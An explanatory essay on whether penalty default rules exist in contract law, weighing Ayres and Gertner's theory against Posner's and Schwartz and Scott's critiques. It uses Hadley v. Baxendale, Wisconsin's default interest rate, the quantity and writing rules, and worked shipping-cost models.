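# Whether penalty default rules exist and work: doctrinal and empirical critiques

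## What is a penalty default rule, and how is it meant to work?

A penalty default rule is a rule of contract law that fills a gap in an agreement with a term that at least one of the parties dislikes. Lawmakers choose such a term on purpose, to give a party that dislikes it a reason to raise the subject during bargaining and so reveal information it might otherwise have kept to itself. The law and economics scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named the idea in 1989 in "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts", an article in the Yale Law Journal. Until then, the usual view was that lawmakers should fill a gap with whatever the parties would have agreed on had they thought about it. In a 2006 symposium in the Florida State University Law Review, the law professor Eric Posner argued that contract law contains no penalty defaults, and Ayres replied that it does and that it should.

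### Gaps and the rules that fill them

Economists use the term "complete contingent contract" for a hypothetical contract that specifies each side's rights and duties in every possible state of the world. No real contract comes close, because thinking through every contingency takes time and money, and most contingencies never happen. Rebecca Stone, in *Democratic Defaults* (2026), distinguishes two ways a contract can fall short. It can omit a term, as when a sale names no price. It can also include a term that covers too many situations, as when a flat promise to deliver on 1 June applies even if the port floods that day, though the parties might have wanted something else in a flood. Only the missing price is literally a gap, but the two shortcomings are much the same for economic purposes, because in both cases the parties have failed to choose the course that would serve them best.

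A default rule is a legal rule that applies when a contract does not address an issue and that the parties may replace by agreement. An express term that replaces it is an opt-out. A mandatory rule is one that the parties cannot replace. For example, they cannot disclaim the duty of good faith under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state. Lawmakers can choose the content of default rules, but they cannot avoid having them. As Richard Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law*, even refusing to enforce any contract with a gap would be a default rule, because it would mean that the parties owe each other nothing when they have not settled the matter themselves.

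Lawmakers conventionally choose a majoritarian default, the term that most parties in that position would have chosen. Under the Code, for example, a buyer whose contract omits the price owes a reasonable price at the time for delivery. Craswell gives two economic reasons for such rules. First, some terms would cost more to write than they are worth, so the parties will accept the default, which should therefore be a good one. Second, when a term is worth writing, a default that already matches what the parties want saves them the expense of writing it.

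Because parties differ, any default lawmakers pick will leave some pairs either paying to replace it or accepting a term that suits them badly. Ayres and Gertner noted that a default that suits the minority may cost less overall than one that suits the majority, if the minority would find it much harder to opt out.

### Filling a gap with an unwelcome term

The case for majoritarian defaults assumes that contracts have gaps because of the cost of drafting. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that people also sometimes leave gaps on purpose. A party may know something that would allow both sides to write a better contract, but keep quiet because it expects that disclosure would reduce its own share of the gains. A majoritarian default does nothing to discourage this silence and can even reward it, since the quiet party gets a decent term without asking for it. Ayres and Gertner proposed that lawmakers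 sometimes fill the gap with a term the parties would *not* want, and leave the parties to write a better one. A penalty default therefore fails if most of the parties it targets leave it in place, which would be a sign of success for a majoritarian default.

The information may be for the other party or for a court, and the two cases work quite differently.

When one party to a contract lacks information, the missing fact is usually about the other party. For example, a buyer knows how much a late or faulty delivery would cost it, but the seller does not. If the default remedy for breach is small, buyers who would lose a lot have a reason to ask for a larger one, and the seller learns from their requests which buyers they are.

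Sometimes, though, one party is mistaken about the law itself. Craswell imagines a default that gives a buyer only a small payment if the seller breaches. The seller knows this, but the buyer believes the payment would be large, and so buys too little insurance and never asks for better terms. If lawmakers change the default to a large payment and the seller leaves it alone, the buyer's belief becomes true. If the seller instead writes a smaller payment into the contract, the buyer can learn the actual remedy by reading the clause.

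A penalty default may be meant to inform the court, even when neither party is hiding anything from the other. The standard example is a sale contract that names no quantity. A court can look up a market price, but it has no comparable way to find out how many tonnes of coal two firms had in mind. The parties can easily write the number down. Under the Code, as Stone notes, courts enforce a sale of goods only up to the quantity shown in the writing, so they cannot enforce a sale if the writing shows none. Ayres and Gertner read this as a default quantity of zero. The parties would hardly have chosen zero, since they meant to trade something, but Ayres and Gertner argued that this default pushes them to set the quantity themselves instead of leaving it to a court, which would do it badly and at public expense.

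Penalty defaults are one type of information-forcing rule, which is any rule that gives a party a reason to disclose what it knows. A statute that orders sellers to disclose defects is also information-forcing, although it fills no gap in a contract. *Contra proferentem* is arguably another example, because courts applying it read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to state their meaning clearly.

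### *Hadley v. Baxendale*

The usual illustration of a penalty default is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, which the Court of Exchequer decided in 1854, 135 years before the theory appeared. The plaintiffs ran a mill at Gloucester, which stopped when its crank shaft broke. The engineers at Greenwich who had made the mill's steam engine needed the broken shaft as a pattern for a new one, so the millers paid the carriers Pickford & Co. £2 4s. to take it there. The carriers' clerk said that a shaft handed over by noon would arrive the next day. Through some neglect it arrived late, which delayed the new shaft by several days, and the millers sued for the profits they had lost in the meantime. A jury found for them, but the court ordered a new trial, and Baron Alderson set out the rule that juries should follow.

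Under Alderson's rule, a party that breaks a contract pays for the losses that arise from the breach in the usual course of things. It pays for unusual losses only if both parties may reasonably be supposed to have contemplated them when they made the contract, which in practice means that somebody must have mentioned the special circumstances. Alderson found that the carriers knew only that the article was a broken mill shaft and that the customers were the millers. For all the carriers knew, the mill had a spare shaft, or had stopped because other machinery was defective too. The jury therefore should not have considered the lost profits.

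The statement of facts at the head of the case report says the millers' servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must be sent immediately. Alderson's judgment proceeds as if the clerk had been told nothing of the kind, and he did not explain the discrepancy. The theory depends only on the rule, but on one version of the facts the case is not an example of a customer who failed to speak up.

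Lawyers now usually put the rule in terms of foreseeable loss. In *Contract Remedies*, Eric Posner (1997) observes that this can't be taken quite literally, because any carrier can foresee that some customers have more at stake than others. He reads courts that call a loss unforeseeable as meaning that it was considerably greater than the average for that kind of breach. The default therefore amounts to a rough cap on damages. The cap doesn't hurt a miller who stands to lose an ordinary sum, but one who stands to lose a great deal will go mostly uncompensated unless it tells the carrier before the contract is made. Alderson came close to this reasoning when he remarked that the parties might have agreed special terms about damages had the carriers known what was at stake, and that it would be unjust to deprive them of that chance.

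Scholars dispute whether the rule is a penalty default, since most shippers might also choose a cap. In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, Adler (1999) describes the rule as the prototype of penalty defaults, then attacks the theory that scholars have drawn from it.

### What has to hold

It is easy to make the mechanism sound automatic. In fact it is a chain, and each of these things has to be true:

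1. The party with the information dislikes the default.
2. That party knows what the default is.
3. It can opt out cheaply.
4. It gains by opting out, even after the other side has reacted to the news.
5. The opt-out reveals something about this particular deal.
6. The other side makes use of what it learns.

A shipper who wrongly believes that the carrier will pay for every loss has no reason to say anything, however harsh the actual rule is. Lawmakers partly control how hard it is to opt out. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres calls the rules that set what parties must do to displace a default "altering rules". A rule that requires only a mention to a clerk makes opting out much easier than one that requires a signed clause.

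A party can also opt out easily without giving the other side any information. Suppose a shipper prints "late delivery will cause serious loss" on every consignment note, for crank shafts and stationery alike. This is a blanket opt-out, a standard clause that displaces the default in every deal, and the carrier learns nothing from it about a particular parcel. Even when an opt-out does reveal information, the other side may be unable to use it. Craswell mentions sellers who run mass businesses and cannot practicably adjust their prices or conduct for individual buyers, so a customer's potential loss may be irrelevant to them.

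If the parties fail to contract around a penalty default, they are worse off than they would be under an ordinary default. Firms that forget about a majoritarian default still end up with a tolerable term, but a penalty default leaves them with one that lawmakers chose because it would not suit them.

### A worked example

Suppose a shipper would lose 100 if a parcel arrived late. The default rule limits the carrier's damages to 20 unless the shipper has disclosed a larger loss. There is a 10% chance of delay, and the carrier can halve that chance by spending 2 on extra care. Competition keeps carriers' prices equal to their expected costs. The example leaves out the basic cost of carriage, which is the same for everyone, and treats everyone as risk-neutral.

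If the shipper stays silent, the carrier expects to pay out 10% of 20, or 2. Extra care would cost the carrier 2 and save it only 1, so it takes no extra care and charges 2. The shipper also bears a 10% chance of an uncompensated loss of 80, which is an expected loss of 8.

If the shipper discloses, the carrier becomes liable for the full 100, and its expected liability is 10. Extra care now saves the carrier 5 and still costs 2, so the carrier takes extra care.

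| | Silent shipper | Disclosing shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier's liability for delay | 20 | 100 |
| Extra care | No | Yes |
| Chance of delay | 10% | 5% |
| Price | 2 | 7 |
| Expected uncompensated loss | 8 | 0 |
| Total cost to the shipper | 10 | 7 |

Disclosure is worth 3 to the shipper, so it will speak up if opting out costs less than 3.

The silent shipper is worse off by that 3 because the carrier does not take extra care with its parcel. It also goes without 80 of compensation if the parcel is delayed, but the lower price of carriage offsets this on average. Its total is 10, the same as a carrier would have to charge if it bore the full loss and took no extra care. In symbols, if the loss is *L*, the chance of delay is *p*, extra care reduces that chance to *q*, and the care costs *k*, then the silent shipper's total is *pL* and the disclosing shipper's is *qL* + *k*. The gain from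 disclosing is (*p* − *q*)*L* − *k*, which here is 5 − 2. The cap does not appear in the formula and matters only in that it must be low enough to stop the carrier from taking extra care anyway. With these numbers, a carrier would take extra care with any parcel on which it was liable for more than 40.

The example also shows why the last item is on the list. Suppose the carrier puts every parcel on the same cart and cannot take extra care with one of them. It would charge a disclosing shipper 10, so the shipper's total cost would be 10 whether or not it disclosed, and even the smallest cost of opting out would deter it from disclosing. (A shipper who fears a large loss might still pay for the cover as insurance, but that would not help the parcel arrive on time.) The example also assumes competition, since a carrier with market power could respond to the disclosure by charging more than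 7.

### Separating and pooling

The rule is meant for cases where the carrier cannot tell one kind of shipper from another, so the example needs a second kind, who would lose only 20 from a delay. The default covers their whole loss, so they pay 2 and have no reason to tell the carrier anything.

If opting out costs less than 3, shippers with 100 at stake tell the carrier and shippers with 20 at stake stay silent. This is a separating outcome, in which different kinds of party choose different terms and so reveal which kind they are. The carrier can therefore infer that a customer who says nothing has little to lose. It also matters that neither kind wants to pass for the other. A low-loss shipper who claimed to have 100 at stake would pay 7 for care worth only 1 to it. Even if the contract fixed damages at 100 whatever the true loss, the shipper's total cost would be 3, compared with 2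 if it stayed silent.

If the cost of opting out rises to 4, the shippers with 100 at stake don't opt out either. In this pooling outcome, every customer accepts the same term and pays 2, and the carrier learns nothing about any of them. The high-loss parcels travel without the extra care, even though that care would cost 2 and save 5.

Suppose instead that the carrier owes full damages unless the contract limits them, and that half the shippers are of each kind, so the average loss is 60. Extra care saves more than it costs on the average parcel, so the carrier takes it with every parcel and charges everyone 5. High-loss shippers have no reason to identify themselves, because the carrier already covers them in full and would raise their price to 7 if they did. Low-loss shippers pay 5 for a service that would cost them 2 if the carrier knew who they were, and some of them may stop shipping.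 Much of the early economic writing in favour of the *Hadley* rule relied on this comparison between the two defaults.

Posner explains that this argument leaves out the fact that low-loss shippers can also opt out, by offering to accept a limit of 20 in return for a lower price. Once they do, the carrier knows that anyone still silent has 100 at stake, and it charges them 7. High-loss shippers will not make the same offer, because with a limit of 20 their total cost would be 10. Full liability can therefore separate the two kinds of shipper just as the cap can, but it is the low-loss shippers who have to speak.

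The two defaults respond somewhat differently to the cost of opting out, however. If opting out costs 4, all shippers stay pooled under the cap. Under full liability, either pooling or separation can last. While the other low-loss shippers stay silent, the price is 5, so no low-loss shipper will opt out alone, spending 4 to save 3. If the others have already opted out, the price for staying silent is 7, so a remaining low-loss shipper gains by spending 4 to save 5.

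## Does contract law contain any penalty default rules?

A worked example can show that a penalty default would be useful, but not that lawmakers have ever adopted one. Posner (2006) called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine" in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. Ayres (2006) disagreed in *Ya-Huh*.

By then the idea was popular with academics. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, counted about twenty articles up to 2006 that took penalty defaults as their central topic, and by 2012 Ayres referred to hundreds that had at least considered using such rules. Judges showed much less interest. Boardman found only about nine cases that cited Ayres and Gertner's idea directly, one of them in the US Supreme Court. The small number of citations is weak evidence about whether such rules exist, because a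 court can apply a rule without having a theory of it. It matters more if a rule must be intended as a penalty default to count as one.

Posner and Ayres had debated a similar question before. Posner had argued that the economic analysis of contracts fails to describe the law. Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, answered that its value lay elsewhere, perhaps mostly in undermining false confidence. If everyone believes that the best default is whatever most parties want, a simple model that supplies a counterexample is a contribution. That defence would hold even if no lawmaker had ever adopted a penalty default. In 2006 Ayres attempted the harder task of showing that some lawmakers had adopted them.

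### Ruling a candidate out

Posner claims that contract law contains no penalty default rules, so one clear example would refute him. To defend the claim, a sceptic has to show that each proposed example is really something else. Boardman describes the main ways of doing this in her discussion of *contra proferentem*, which she counts as a penalty default and Posner does not. The sceptic can argue that the rule is mandatory, so the parties cannot contract around it, that it is majoritarian, or that it is a rule of interpretation, which gives meaning to words the parties wrote rather than filling a gap.

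A default rule can be hard to distinguish from a mandatory one. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.*, a 1962 Oklahoma case, a coal company promised a couple that it would restore their land after strip-mining it, but didn't. The restoration would have cost about $29,000 and added about $300 to the land's value, and the court awarded $300. Ayres and Gertner wrote that the court had either made a mandatory rule without admitting it or set a default so strong that the couple's express terms failed to displace it. Such a rule gives the parties no reason to reveal information, because revealing it doesn't help them.

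A sceptic can also argue that some supposed penalty defaults exist because of the difficulties courts face. A legislature may refuse to enforce oral deals because witnesses lie, and a judge may refuse to enforce a vague deal because there is no sensible way to work out what the loser owes. But this argument is awkward for a sceptic, because Ayres and Gertner themselves thought that some penalty defaults exist to stop parties from leaving judges work that judges do badly. The two sides may therefore agree about why such a rule exists and disagree only about whether to call it a penalty default.

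### Wisconsin's default interest rate

Ayres began his argument for penalty defaults with a Wisconsin statute. According to Schwartz and Scott (2016) in *Default Rule Project*, the statute sets the default interest rate for consumer loans, which induces lenders who want a higher rate to say so.

Wisconsin's general provision on interest has the form of a penalty default. According to FindLaw's *Interest Rates Laws in Wisconsin*, the rate is 5% unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. Under the text published by the Wisconsin Legislature, the writing must express the other rate clearly, and the rate must stay within ceilings set by other sections. In *Severson Agri-Service v. Lander*, a 1992 case in the Legislature's notes on the section, a merchant opened an account for a customer and first mentioned interest of 24% in statements sent afterwards. The merchant got only the statutory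 rate. A lender that acts in time can opt out fairly easily, since another case in the notes holds that the borrower need not have signed the writing.

The 5% rate is a good candidate for a penalty default rule. It is a default because the parties can change it. Few commercial lenders would choose to lend to consumers at 5%, so it is hard to call it the term that most such parties want. The rate also requires no interpretation because it is a number, and the lender, who dislikes it, is the party that knows what rate it intends to charge.

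Schwartz and Scott object that a party discloses information whenever it changes any default rule, so the example is too weak unless the disclosure leads to better performance of the contract. The objection has some force, because an interest rate is the price of a loan and most borrowers would find out the price anyway. But the customer in *Severson* had apparently opened an account without hearing about the 24% rate. A customer who knew the rate could have paid sooner or bought elsewhere.

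The same 5% rate also applies to debts where nobody thought about interest. In another of the noted cases, a creditor owed a fixed sum can collect interest from the day payment was due. Two businesses that forget to provide for late payment might have agreed on a modest rate like this one, so for them it is an ordinary majoritarian default. Whether a rule is a penalty default can therefore depend on who falls under it. The same sentence of the statute is a penalty default for a consumer lender but probably not for an unpaid supplier.

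Posner's conclusion would still hold if a consumer-credit statute didn't count as contract "doctrine", but it would then apply only to the rules that judges make.

### The *Hadley* limit

Most of the argument has been about *Hadley v. Baxendale*. In *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, Geis (2005) gives both a majoritarian and a penalty-default explanation of the rule, but the two tend to fit the same facts. Geis explains that economic theory favours the *Hadley* limit as a way of drawing out information when many buyers place a low value on performance, a few place a high value on it, and sellers can't tell them apart. But most buyers in such a market would be content with a limit anyway.

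In the shipping example, suppose there are 100 shippers, of whom 90 would lose 20 from a late parcel and 10 would lose 100, and that opting out costs 1. As before, a parcel has a 10% chance of delay, and the carrier can halve that chance by spending 2 on extra care.

With liability capped at 20, the 90 low-loss shippers say nothing and the 10 with valuable parcels disclose that fact, at a total cost of 10. With full liability, the average loss is 28, which is too small to justify extra care, so the carrier takes none and charges everybody 2.8. A low-loss shipper could cut its price to 2 by accepting a limit, but it would spend 1 to save 0.8. So nobody discloses anything, and the valuable parcels travel without extra care. If the low-loss shippers had all opted out already, they would stay opted out, but at a total cost of 90. A lawmaker who cared only about saving the parties trouble would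 choose the cap, and so would one who cared only about information.

If the numbers are reversed, so that 90 shippers have 100 at stake, all 90 have to opt out of the cap. Under full liability, the carrier charges 6.6 to anyone who doesn't opt out, and the 10 low-loss shippers opt out to save 4.6 each. Both defaults reveal which shippers have high losses, but full liability requires 80 fewer opt-outs. The wish for information gives a lawmaker no reason in either market to pick the term that most shippers dislike.

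The result can change with other figures. If extra care costs 1.5, opting out costs 3.2 and 60 of the 100 shippers have 100 at stake, full liability can leave all the shippers pooled while the unpopular cap separates them. But the 60 opt-outs would cost 192 in total, and the better-matched care would save only 20. To be worthwhile, a disliked term must draw out information that a popular one would not, and that information must be worth more than it costs to obtain.

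Nobody has shown that the *Hadley* courts had such an unusual market in mind, and the rule applies to contracts of every kind. Carriers often limit their liability by contract and sell separate cover for expensive goods, which suggests that a limit suits most of their customers, or at least the carriers. Alderson's opinion does not settle the matter either. His remark about special terms concerned justice to the carriers, and he did not propose the rule as a way to make millers disclose their special circumstances.

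So the majoritarian explanation fits *Hadley* at least as well. The rule still gives shippers with a lot at stake a reason to say so. Whether that makes it a penalty default depends on whether a rule can be majoritarian for most of the people it governs and a penalty for the rest.

### Sales that name no quantity

The majoritarian explanation does not account well for the Uniform Commercial Code's treatment of a sale that names no quantity, since the parties plainly meant to trade something.

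A more promising explanation is that courts refuse to enforce a sale with no stated quantity because they cannot calculate a remedy. The usual remedy for a broken sale is the difference between the contract price and the market price, multiplied by the quantity. Suppose a seller promised coal at 50 a tonne, the market price rose to 60, and the seller refused to deliver. The buyer has lost 10 a tonne, but a court cannot calculate the total loss without knowing how many tonnes were promised. Schwartz and Scott call a contract "obligationally incomplete" when it lacks a term that a court would need to supply a remedy, and they give quantity as their example.

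Courts can sometimes work out a quantity, though. The Code allows a buyer to promise to purchase all the coal it needs, and in a dispute a court will hear evidence about what the buyer's needs were in good faith. Those parties did at least agree on a measure, but even without one a court could probably make some estimate from past orders or the size of the buyer's furnaces. This would be slow, and the estimate would often be wrong. The law instead makes the parties set the quantity themselves, which is much the same as Ayres and Gertner's explanation of the zero default. A sceptic who explains the rule by the burden on courts has accepted most of that theory and is objecting to the word "penalty".

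### Contracts that must be in writing

The quantity rule can also be explained as a rule about evidence, because it is part of a broader requirement of written evidence. American law, following an English statute of 1677, applies that requirement to certain contracts, including sales of land, promises to pay somebody else's debt and, under the Code, most sales of goods for $500 or more. According to the Code's official comment, quantity is the only term that the writing for a sale of goods must contain. It may leave out the price, the time and place of delivery and the quality of the goods.

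According to the comment, the writing is meant to give some basis for believing that the oral evidence concerns a real transaction. This explains fairly well why quantity gets special treatment. A dishonest seller who took an order for 100 tonnes gains most by swearing that it was for 10,000, because damages grow in proportion to the quantity. Lying about the price is less useful, since a court can compare the claimed price with the market.

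The exceptions are a better test of the two explanations. A court will enforce an oral sale if the defendant admits in court to making it, up to the quantity admitted. It will also enforce one for goods that the buyer has already received and accepted. These exceptions make sense if the rule is meant to prevent false testimony, because an admission or an accepted delivery is good evidence that a deal took place. They make less sense if the rule is meant to punish people for not writing things down, since the careless party should then lose even when everybody agrees about what happened.

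A writing requirement also may not fill a gap. Two firms can settle every term of a sale by telephone, leaving nothing for the law to add. The requirement can be called a default only by saying that the law presumes people do not want a legally enforceable deal, and that they opt out by signing something. Scholars sometimes talk this way. Craswell's survey, for example, includes a section on formalities as default rules in its part on information-forcing rules. But the firms cannot agree by telephone to do without the writing, so the requirement looks more like one of Ayres's altering rules, which govern how parties opt out of a default.

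On balance, evidence seems the better explanation of the writing requirement as a whole, but it explains the quantity rule less completely. The Code does not let courts estimate a quantity even when a signed paper proves that the sale was real, though a legislature worried only about lying could have allowed it.

### Agreements too indefinite to enforce

Under judge-made common law, a court will not enforce an agreement that leaves essential terms open. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), the standard New York case, an architect had promised a draftsman "a fair share" of the profits on top of a salary, and the court held that the promise of a share was too vague to enforce. Boardman notes that Ayres and Gertner regarded this general rule as a penalty default too.

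The traditional justification is majoritarian. Schwartz and Scott explain that courts presumed people who had not agreed on the important terms did not yet mean to be legally bound. If the presumption is right, refusing to enforce the deal gives the parties what they wanted and penalises nobody.

The history of the rule suggests that the presumption was often wrong. In the twentieth century, the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin complained that courts were throwing out incomplete agreements that the parties had apparently meant to be binding. The Code and the Second Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by a body of lawyers and academics, addressed this complaint by allowing a court to enforce an agreement with important terms missing if it believes that the parties meant to be bound. Parties who never meant to be bound are still free, as they were under the old rule,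 but those who did mean to be bound now get help from the court. Under the old rule, they lost their contract for failing to complete it, which is just how a penalty default should work. Schwartz and Scott report that many common law courts, especially in New York, still apply the old rule.

Schwartz and Scott's position looks inconsistent at first. They write that penalty defaults, measured by drafters' ability to create them, "have been and will continue to be a null set". Ten pages earlier, they describe the indefiniteness rule as a structural information-forcing rule because it gives future parties a reason to specify the terms they would otherwise leave blank.

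The two statements are compatible only because the one about the null set is narrower than it sounds. By "drafters" Schwartz and Scott mean the professors and lawyers on the committees that write restatements and uniform laws, but judges made the indefiniteness rule. The rule is also "structural", meaning that it governs how parties contract without prescribing any content. A court can tell the parties to name a quantity without knowing what it should be, whereas the penalty defaults that Schwartz and Scott doubt would require drafters to know a great deal about each trade. Finally, they define a penalty default as a rule that makes the better-informed party disclose something to the *other party*, while the indefiniteness rule mainly produces information for courts. So their conclusion is weaker than Posner's, even though they cite Posner as reaching the same result by different reasoning.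 Even if drafters have never created an *efficient* penalty default, they may have created inefficient ones, and judges may have created others.

Schwartz and Scott also say that contracting parties would accept the indefiniteness rule if they thought about it. A firm might well prefer a system where judges don't invent terms, even if it would hate to lose a contract because it forgot to write something down. If that is right, the rule is majoritarian as a general policy but a penalty in the particular case. Schwartz and Scott, two of the sharpest critics of penalty defaults, argue that drafters should leave the common law's fallback rules alone, including this one, which is among those that most resemble a penalty default.

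### The formalist objection

Posner accepted that contract law has many default rules but denied that any are penalties. In the same symposium, Bridgeman's *Default Rules, Penalty Default Rules, and New Formalism* (2006) discussed the more radical view of the "new formalists", whom he thought Schwartz and Scott represented best, that there are very few default rules of any kind. According to the abstract in the FSU Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, they regard most supposed default rules as vague standards that do more harm than good. Bridgeman suggested that Posner's article had inadvertently led up to this broader argument.

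A rule specifies in advance what will happen, while a standard requires the parties to behave reasonably and leaves a court to decide later what that meant. Schwartz and Scott argue that a default standard saves firms almost nothing, because firms can write "each party shall act reasonably" into a contract themselves at almost no cost. Firms tend to avoid such terms because litigating what the phrase requires is expensive.

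This matters for penalty defaults because a party must be able to predict what a default will do to it before it will bargain to avoid it. Five per cent and a quantity of zero are both predictable. The *Hadley* limit is much less predictable because it depends on what the parties contemplated, and a miller can't be sure how much it has to tell a clerk before the carrier becomes liable for a stopped mill. American law has, if anything, made the limit harder to predict. Under an older test, the party in breach was liable if it had tacitly agreed to bear the loss, but the Second Restatement replaced this with a test of whether it had reason to know of the loss. The formalist objection is therefore strongest against *Hadley*, the best-known candidate, and has little force against the quantity rule.

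### Purpose, effect or dislike

Much of the disagreement is really about what "penalty default" means, and each of the available definitions has something wrong with it.

The loosest definition of a penalty default requires only that at least one party dislike the rule, and nearly every default meets it. In their model of how drafters choose rules, Schwartz and Scott assume that someone will usually dislike the choice. The Uniform Commercial Code's reasonable-price rule displeases any seller who hoped for a higher price. If that makes it a penalty default, the term no longer distinguishes penalty defaults from other default rules.

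Schwartz and Scott report that Ayres defines a penalty default as a rule that induces parties to reveal information they would otherwise keep private. They reply that this risks turning all defaults into penalty defaults, because opting out of an ordinary default also reveals information. Under the Code, for example, the risk of damage to goods normally passes to the buyer along with possession. A seller that insists on passing the risk earlier, at the factory gate, reveals something about how far it trusts the haulier, but nobody would call the ordinary rule a penalty. Schwartz and Scott would therefore count a rule as a penalty default only if the information it reveals lets the parties perform the contract more efficiently. This restriction is sensible, but it means that the same rule can be a penalty default in one trade and not in another, depending on whether the other side can use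 what it learns.

Studying a penalty default's effects through reported cases is also difficult. Schwartz and Scott note that courts can develop a default only while parties keep leaving the relevant gap in their contracts. Manufacturers began routinely disclaiming responsibility for consequential losses in the 1930s, and then the implied warranty of merchantability itself (a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use), which left judges few warranty gaps to fill. A penalty default that worked perfectly would likewise disappear from the case reports because everyone would contract around it, and the cases that do reach court come disproportionately from people for whom the rule failed.

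The strictest definition of a penalty default depends on the lawmaker's purpose. Boardman notes that people may disagree about whether a rule counts only if courts recognise it as a penalty. If that recognition is required, most of the candidates are doubtful, because judges and drafters had settled these rules long before the theory appeared in 1989, although Boardman mentions a 1964 casebook as a precursor. Lawmakers can want to encourage people to disclose information without knowing any economics, but they should then have left some sign of that aim. There are clearer signs outside contract law. In the same symposium, Bradley Karkkainen described environmental rules that take effect only if a regulated firm fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own.

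It also helps to ask whether most of the parties affected would reject the term.

| Rule | Chosen to make someone speak? | Produces useful information? | Unwelcome to someone? | Unwelcome to most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's 5% rate, for consumer lenders | Plausibly | Sometimes, for borrowers | Yes | Yes |
| *Hadley* limit | Little sign of it | Where carriers can vary their care | Yes | Probably not |
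| No enforcement without a quantity | Partly, alongside evidence | Yes, for courts | Yes | Yes |
| Writing requirement | Mainly for evidence | Yes, for courts | Yes | Probably, among those who deal orally and mean it |
| Common law indefiniteness rule | Not on the traditional account | Yes, for courts | Yes | Only if most meant to be bound |

The quantity rule is the strongest candidate for a penalty default among the general rules of contract law. Hardly anyone wants the term it supplies, parties can easily contract around it, and when they do, courts get a number they would otherwise have to guess. To reject it, a sceptic must insist that the drafters cared only about evidence, or that a penalty default must inform the other party. Wisconsin's interest rate rule more clearly has the purpose of a penalty default, but its scope is much narrower. The indefiniteness rule qualifies when people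 meant to be bound and still lose their contract, so it is a stronger candidate in New York than under the Code. The writing requirement is information-forcing, but there are better reasons to treat it as a rule of evidence than as a penalty default.

*Hadley* is the weakest of the well-known examples, which is unfortunate because much of the theory rests on it. Posner's scepticism about *Hadley* is persuasive. His scepticism goes too far as a claim about all of contract law, unless "penalty default" means a rule that lawmakers consciously designed to make one party disclose a secret for the other's benefit. None of the judge-made rules considered here clearly meets that definition. The rules with the best claim to be penalty defaults mostly get the parties to write down something they both already know.

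## Can lawmakers know enough to choose an efficient penalty default?

A lawmaker who wants a damages rule to draw out information has to decide which customers should have to reveal how much they stand to lose. A cap on damages, such as the *Hadley* limit, puts that burden on customers with a lot at stake, while full liability puts it on those with little. Economists have worked out fairly exactly when each rule does better, which depends on how many customers there are of each kind, what extra care costs and achieves, and how expensive it is to opt out. Several critics doubt that lawmakers could find these things out.

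### When a cap beats full liability

In *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*, Bebchuk and Shavell (1991) used a formal model to compare limiting damages to foreseeable losses with full liability. Common law countries and France limit damages in this way, while German law starts from full liability. Bebchuk and Shavell had presented an early version in 1983, six years before Ayres and Gertner named the penalty default.

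In the model, a minority of buyers place a high value on performance and the rest a low value. Competing sellers cannot tell the two kinds apart, but they can make performance more likely by spending more on care. A buyer may state its kind when it makes the contract, at a combined cost of *k* to itself and the seller. Under the cap, the seller owes at most the low value unless the buyer has said its value is high. Under full liability, the seller owes whatever the buyer loses unless the buyer has accepted the lower limit by saying its value is low.

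Sellers who know which buyers are high-value can take great care for them and little for the others, instead of giving everyone something in between. Communication costs least when only the smaller group speaks, since sellers can infer that the silent buyers belong to the other group. Suppose high-value buyers are the smaller group and make up a share *a* of the market, each spends *k* to identify itself, and better-matched care is worth *I* per buyer on average. The information is then worth its cost if *ak* is less than *I*.

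In Bebchuk and Shavell's numerical example, 80% of buyers value performance at $50 and 20% at $500. A seller can spend $20, $30 or $50 on care, for a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of performing. If the seller cannot tell the buyers apart, it does best to spend $30 on each, and the contracts are worth an average of $82 after the cost of care. If it can tell them apart, it spends $20 on each low-value buyer and $50 on each high-value buyer, and the average rises to $92. Telling the seller how much one values performance costs a buyer $3, so the average cost across all buyers is $0.60 if only the high-value buyers do so and $2.40 if only the low-value buyers do.

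Both rules get the buyers to identify themselves in this example, so the cap's only advantage is that it saves $1.80 worth of trouble. Bebchuk and Shavell regard such savings as the cap's main advantage in general. The choice of rule should therefore matter little in contracts negotiated at length, where one more clause adds almost no work. They thought it mattered more in the vast number of short, routine deals, such as ordering a minor service by telephone.

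In their model, the cap always produces the best possible result when the information is worth its cost. Full liability never does, because either nobody speaks or the larger group does. When the information is not worth its cost, full liability is better as long as everybody stays silent, because sellers then choose the right amount of care for the average buyer. But low-value buyers may speak up even when it is wasteful, because the price everyone pays includes a contribution to other people's large losses. A low-value buyer will spend money to avoid that contribution, which leaves the remaining buyers paying more.

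A few of their conclusions require hardly any data. If sellers don't realise that high-value buyers exist, the cap is never worse than full liability. In the shipping example with 10 high-loss shippers in every 100, carriers under full liability who thought a late parcel never cost anyone more than 20 would charge 2 and take no extra care. They would lose an average of 80 on every 100 parcels, and no shipper would have a reason to correct them. The cap also suits a miller that can protect itself cheaply, for instance by keeping a spare shaft, because it can do so and pay the ordinary price without telling the carrier anything.

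### What drafters would have to find out

Schwartz and Scott use a similar model of the shipping industry to reach a discouraging conclusion. They write *v*ₕ and *v*ₗ for the high and low values that buyers place on punctual delivery, *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ for the prices that carriers charge when they know which kind of buyer they are serving, and *c* for the cost of opting out. Under the cap, a silent high-value buyer gets only the low compensation at the low price, which they count as *v*ₗ − *p*ₗ. If it opts out, it gets *v*ₕ − *p*ₕ − *c*. It therefore opts out if

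*v*ₕ − *v*ₗ > *p*ₕ − *p*ₗ + *c*

The left side is what the buyer gains from a contract that suits it, and the right side is the price increase plus the cost of opting out.

The left side of this condition has to account for the chance of delay. In the shipping example, a late parcel costs a high-loss shipper 80 more than a low-loss one, but only one parcel in ten is late, so the left side is 8. The price rises by 5, so the shipper opts out if *c* is less than 3, as before. Using 80 on the left side would wrongly imply that the shipper opts out whenever *c* is less than 75.

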